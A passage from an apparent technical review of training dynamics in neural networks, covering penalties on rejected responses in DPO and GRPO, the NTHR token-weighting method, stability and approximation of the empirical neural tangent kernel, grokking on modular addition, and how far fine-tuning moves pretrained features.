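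In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the penalty itself when training models that handle images as well as text. They argue that $\beta(1-a)$ still pushes too hard on rejected responses that are already fairly unlikely. Their method adds a "cooling weight", which falls towards zero as the model's average log-probability per token for the rejected response falls. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.6 on MMBench with this method, compared with 84.9 with DPO and 86.9 with GRPO. The method also has a preliminary SFT stage, which the paper describes as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but the printed formula instead penalises them for becoming too likely. However, the paper attributes most of the gain to the cooling weight, based on ablations that remove parts of the method in turn.

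### Correct steps inside wrong answers

GRPO is on-policy, so it should suffer less from squeezing. But Deng, Ren, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) found displacement with GRPO too, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and six of eight responses are correct, each correct response has a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Every token in a response gets the same weight, even tokens in a wrong response that didn't contribute to the mistake.

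Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses per mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured how the probability of its correct responses changed, and then reset the model. The probability of many correct responses barely rose, and in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell for a substantial share of them. When the researchers repeated the updates without penalties, the gains were generally much larger.

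The wrong answers to the worst-affected questions were often nearly right. One question asks how many odd numbers below 30 are prime. The wrong response lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole response, including the correct list of primes. The correct responses contain the same steps, so the penalty lowers their probability as well.

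Dropping the penalties altogether is a poor solution. It lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests from 41.14 to 39.84. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on selected tokens, with a method they call negative token hidden reward (NTHR). For each token in a wrong response, they compare it with every token in the correct responses by multiplying two similarities:

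$$\big\langle e_y - \pi,\; e_{y'} - \pi' \big\rangle \cdot \langle h, h' \rangle$$

The left factor compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions, and the right factor compares its hidden embeddings. The sum of these products estimates how much penalising the token would hold down the probability of the correct responses. Tokens that score above a threshold receive a smaller penalty or none. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens included "prime", "odd" and "intersection".

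In the single-update test, NTHR increased the gains of correct responses for every question. Sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, which is good evidence that the score finds the right ones. The effect on test performance is smaller. These are the average scores on the five tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
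| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training questions | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The average score rises in every row, but a few questions account for much of the gain. The 3B model's score on AMC, a set of competition problems, rose by 12.5 points, while its scores on the other four tests together fell slightly. Each AMC problem is worth 2.5 points, so the model's whole average gain comes from five more correct answers. Most of the 0.8-point average gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from one more correct answer on AIME24, another competition set.

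*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools while working on an answer, and links displacement to the collapse of their training. According to its theorem, penalising wrong responses holds back correct ones more when the wrong responses are unlikely, the factor Ren and Sutherland emphasise, and when their embeddings resemble those of correct responses, the factor Razin and colleagues emphasise.

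## When does a theory of small updates stop applying?

Ren and Sutherland explain SFT and DPO by adding up the effects of thousands of small updates. The one-step formula holds for each update, whatever the eNTK, $K$, is at that step. Adding up the effects is harder to justify, because an example that strongly affects another at the start of training may hardly affect it later. Their explanations therefore depend on $K$ staying fairly stable.

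### What has to stay stable

In the kernel regime, $K$ barely changes during training, and the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity. Apart from whatever the untrained network already produced, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)\,\lambda_i$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training examples, and training only chooses the weights $\lambda_i$. Feature learning changes the network's internal representations, and $K$ with them. Two inputs that had little to do with each other at the start can then come to affect each other strongly.

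Ren assumes only that an update's relative influence on different examples stays fairly stable. $K$ itself can change, but if training on a 4 affects 9s more than 0s at one point, it should still do so later. To check this on MNIST, he measured the overall size of $K$ between digits over about 1,000 passes through the data. The first 30 or so were "a bit messy". After that, the size of $K$ still changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits was fairly stable. A stable ranking can explain which digits the network confuses, but determining when one influence overtakes another requires the actual sizes.

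Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, split $K$ in a way that shows where changes can come from. If the last layer multiplies the features $h(x)$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, then

$$K(x_o, x_u) = W\,\kappa(x_o, x_u)\,W^\top + \langle h(x_o), h(x_u)\rangle\, I$$

Here $\kappa$ is the eNTK of the earlier layers, which measures how updating their parameters on one input moves the features of the other input. The term with the identity matrix $I$ comes from training the last layer. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of the squeezing effect holds the features fixed, which leaves only that term and makes $K$ constant. Once the features move, their inner products change, and so does $K$. Razin and colleagues needed moving features to explain why "Yes" lost probability when they trained a model to prefer it.

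### A cheaper way to measure the kernel

Checking whether $K$ is stable requires computing it, which takes a lot of memory. For a network with $O$ outputs, $K$ contains an $O \times O$ table for every pair of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, $K$ has 250 billion entries, which take up more than 1.8 terabytes.

Mohamadi and colleagues replace each table with a single number. They add up the network's outputs, divide by $\sqrt{O}$, and take the inner product of the gradients of this sum on the two inputs:

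$$\hat{K}(x_o, x_u) = \Big\langle \nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{O}}\sum_i z_i(x_o),\; \nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{O}}\sum_i z_i(x_u) \Big\rangle$$

The approximate table has this number all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This cuts memory by a factor of $O^2$, so the CIFAR-10 kernel needs about 18 gigabytes. It also cuts computation by a factor of up to $O^3$.

The approximation works at the start of training because the rows of $W$ are random and independent. In a wide network, this makes the entries of $W\kappa W^\top$ that link different outputs relatively small and the diagonal entries nearly equal. For fully connected networks, the researchers proved that the relative error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. Training makes $W$ less random, and the proof no longer applies. In experiments with four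 kinds of image network, the approximate and full kernels seemed to become less similar during training. Yet within 50 passes through the data, kernel regression gave almost identical predictions with either kernel, and the researchers could not explain why.

The diagonal form also assumes that a push on one logit affects only the same logit on the other input, as in the invented example with the digits 4, 9 and 0. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the tables of most practical networks are very far from diagonal. This matters because most of Ren's analysis, as he admits, uses only the overall size of $K$, although $K$ can also change the direction of the push. An update that raises "4" on one picture might mainly raise "9" on another, or lower it, and the size of $K$ would be the same either way.

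The savings let Mohamadi and colleagues study all of CIFAR-10, whereas an influential 2020 study had used 500 images. They found that the kernel was still changing after 50 passes through the data, contrary to the earlier result. In two of the four kinds of network, it kept changing until about the 150th pass, by which time the training error had reached zero.

### Grokking and modular addition

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on arithmetic could fit their training examples perfectly, fail on all the others, and then generalise much later. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), on which Sutherland is the senior author, attributes this delay to the networks leaving the kernel regime late.

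Their task is addition modulo $p$, in which numbers wrap around at $p$ as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 95 plus 5 is 3. There are $p^2$ pairs to add. The network has a separate on/off input for each number, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

Suppose someone relabels the numbers at random, so that the switch for 5 now stands for 62. Gradient descent learns the relabelled problem as well, on average, as the original, because the random initial weights don't favour any switch. A learning method with this property is called permutation-equivariant, and for such a method the orderly table of sums is no easier to learn than a scrambled version.

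This severely limits a kernel method, which fixes $K$ before using any data and always predicts with a combination of $n$ similarity functions, one for each training example. Those functions would have to work for ordinary addition and all the scrambled versions, which differ too much for a small number of functions to fit. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of all cases, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the full network has the same symmetry, but it isn't subject to this limit because it can build new features from the training data.

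For a version of the task with squared error, the researchers proved that kernel regression with the network's own initial eNTK can still fit the training data exactly if the hidden layer is wide enough. A network in the kernel regime can therefore memorise its training data with perfect accuracy while learning almost nothing about the remaining cases.

Outside the kernel regime, far fewer examples can be enough. The classification theorem covers networks that fit the training data with a large margin (the correct logit minus the largest other logit) relative to their largest weight. Earlier work had shown that the popular optimiser AdamW implicitly limits the largest weight. The networks covered by the theorem need about $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly 2,050 of 9,409 pairs, or 22 per cent, for $p = 97$, and about 10 per cent for $p$ near 1,000.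 The fraction a kernel method needs does not shrink as $p$ grows.

The theorem doesn't give the size of that constant fraction, so it cannot show that kernel methods need more than 22 per cent at $p = 97$. The two results also concern different kinds of error. The kernel limit is about squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error and still classify every example correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy, but do not prove it. The comparison is cleaner when the network is given two numbers and a proposed sum and predicts whether the sum is right. Both theorems then concern squared error, and kernel methods need a constant fraction of the $p^3$ cases while the network needs roughly $p^2$ of them.

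The theorems do not show whether gradient descent finds such networks, so the researchers tested this with two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer. For classification they used $2p^{5/3}$ training pairs, which would be about 4,100 at $p = 97$. The networks eventually generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with $p$. The eNTK hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then it changed sharply.

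The researchers measured the absolute difference between the current kernel and the initial one. This difference would also rise if every similarity grew by the same factor. But multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change the predictions of kernel regression, so that kind of growth would not explain why the networks began to generalise.

They also started training from smaller weights, which shortened the delay between fitting and generalising and eventually removed it. Small weights have to grow a lot before the network can fit the data, and that growth takes the network out of the kernel regime before it has memorised the training set. This intervention is better evidence than the timing of the eNTK's change alone. However, the networks with smaller initial weights took longer to generalise, so it is not a practical cure.

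### What later grokking papers add

Two papers from 2026 support the idea that features keep changing after a network has fitted its data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on the other pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

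They also periodically fitted a separate last layer to the network's current features, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy over 3,000 updates before the network's own last layer did. Useful features can therefore exist well before the network's answers reflect them, which the two-stage account of memorising and then generalising leaves out. Their training method takes fixed-length steps however small the gradient is, so the features may change at a different rate under ordinary gradient descent.

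Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, compare how long fitting and simplification take. They prove that, in deep networks without nonlinearities, the time needed to reach a low training loss grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Weight decay simplifies the representation more slowly, in a time that grows as a power of the precision. Both results depend on assumptions about late training. The extension to ordinary ReLU networks also assumes that each training example eventually stops switching hidden units on or off, which they do not prove.

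A large model need not start in the kernel regime. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied models that add up products of weights, including one closely related to modular addition. They found a kernel regime when each factor in a product had its own weights, but not when the factors shared weights.

### How far fine-tuning moves the features

Fine-tuning starts from features that are already useful, so it may not need to change them much. In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied what determines how much these features change. Fine-tuning usually begins by attaching a new, randomly initialised output layer, or task head, to a pretrained network. One can train the head alone for a while before training it together with the rest of the network.

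In each step of full fine-tuning, the change in the features depends on $\kappa$, on the head's gradient, and on the gap between the label and the prediction, which is $-G$. The researchers call the average size of this gap at the start of full fine-tuning the initial energy. If $h_0$ and $p_0$ are the features and predictions at that point and $h_T$ the features at the end, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert \le c \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p_0 \rVert$$

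for some constant $c$. They describe the bound as loose, and its derivation relies on approximations. It does explain why a head trained to convergence leaves the features almost unchanged: little error remains to move them. Another group had recommended such training in 2022 to protect pretrained features. A random head leaves a large error and also pushes the features in inconsistent directions at first.

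Ren and colleagues found that it was often best to train the head only partway. In one experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, stopping when the head reached about 85 per cent training accuracy often gave better final results than training it to convergence. Across ten combinations of pretraining and new task, covering images and molecules, stopping early beat both 200 passes of head training and none at all. The gain over 200 passes ranged from 0.07 percentage points to almost 20. The largest gain was for a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned to recognise flowers, which scored 63.7 per cent with early stopping, 44.0 after 200 passes and 60.7 with no head training. The researchers chose each stopping point by validation accuracy, so using the method requires a search for every new task.

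They also varied the initial energy without changing how long they trained the head, by using label smoothing, which replaces a label's probability of one with a slightly lower value. A head trained on smoothed labels still has some error when full fine-tuning switches to the ordinary labels. In one test, smoothing the labels only while training the head raised accuracy from 93.9 to 94.3 per cent. Smoothing them in both stages removed the extra error and most of the gain. Smoothing them only during full fine-tuning moved the features further but lowered accuracy to 93.2 per cent, so the direction of the movement matters as well as its size.

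### Do language models stay in the kernel regime?

Ren contrasts these experiments with language model fine-tuning, which he says often stays in the kernel regime, where features are almost static. He considers the usefulness of his analysis "less certain" if features change substantially. He cites theoretical work from 2020 for the stability of $K$, rather than measurements of language models.

The few measurements of language models give mixed results. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* found that the kernel barely changed, which supports Ren. But in Reddy and colleagues' Mistral model, fine-tuning on insecure code greatly changed which examples had gradients similar to those of harmful answers.

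The theory is harder to apply to long reinforcement learning runs. Deng and colleagues reset the model after each update when they measured GRPO's effect on correct responses, so their experiment cannot show whether $K$ stays stable over thousands of updates. GRPO also keeps sampling new responses, so the examples that affect one another change even if the similarity between any two fixed responses does not. A direct test would record $K$ for a fixed set of responses throughout a long run, then check whether early values predict later changes in probability.

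The theory would have other gaps even if $K$ were perfectly stable. Ren warns that a higher probability for correct responses does not necessarily mean better reasoning, generalisation or alignment. His framework also simplifies the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and leaves out its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text. He suggests combining the theory with research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. His experiments use language models with up to about 3 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the same patterns hold at the scale of today's leading models.

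One might infer from modular addition that a language model's behaviour could also change long after its fine-tuning loss has levelled off, but the grokking papers do not show this. Mohamadi and colleagues started from random weights and repeated the same small dataset for up to 200,000 steps, which is very unlike ordinary fine-tuning.
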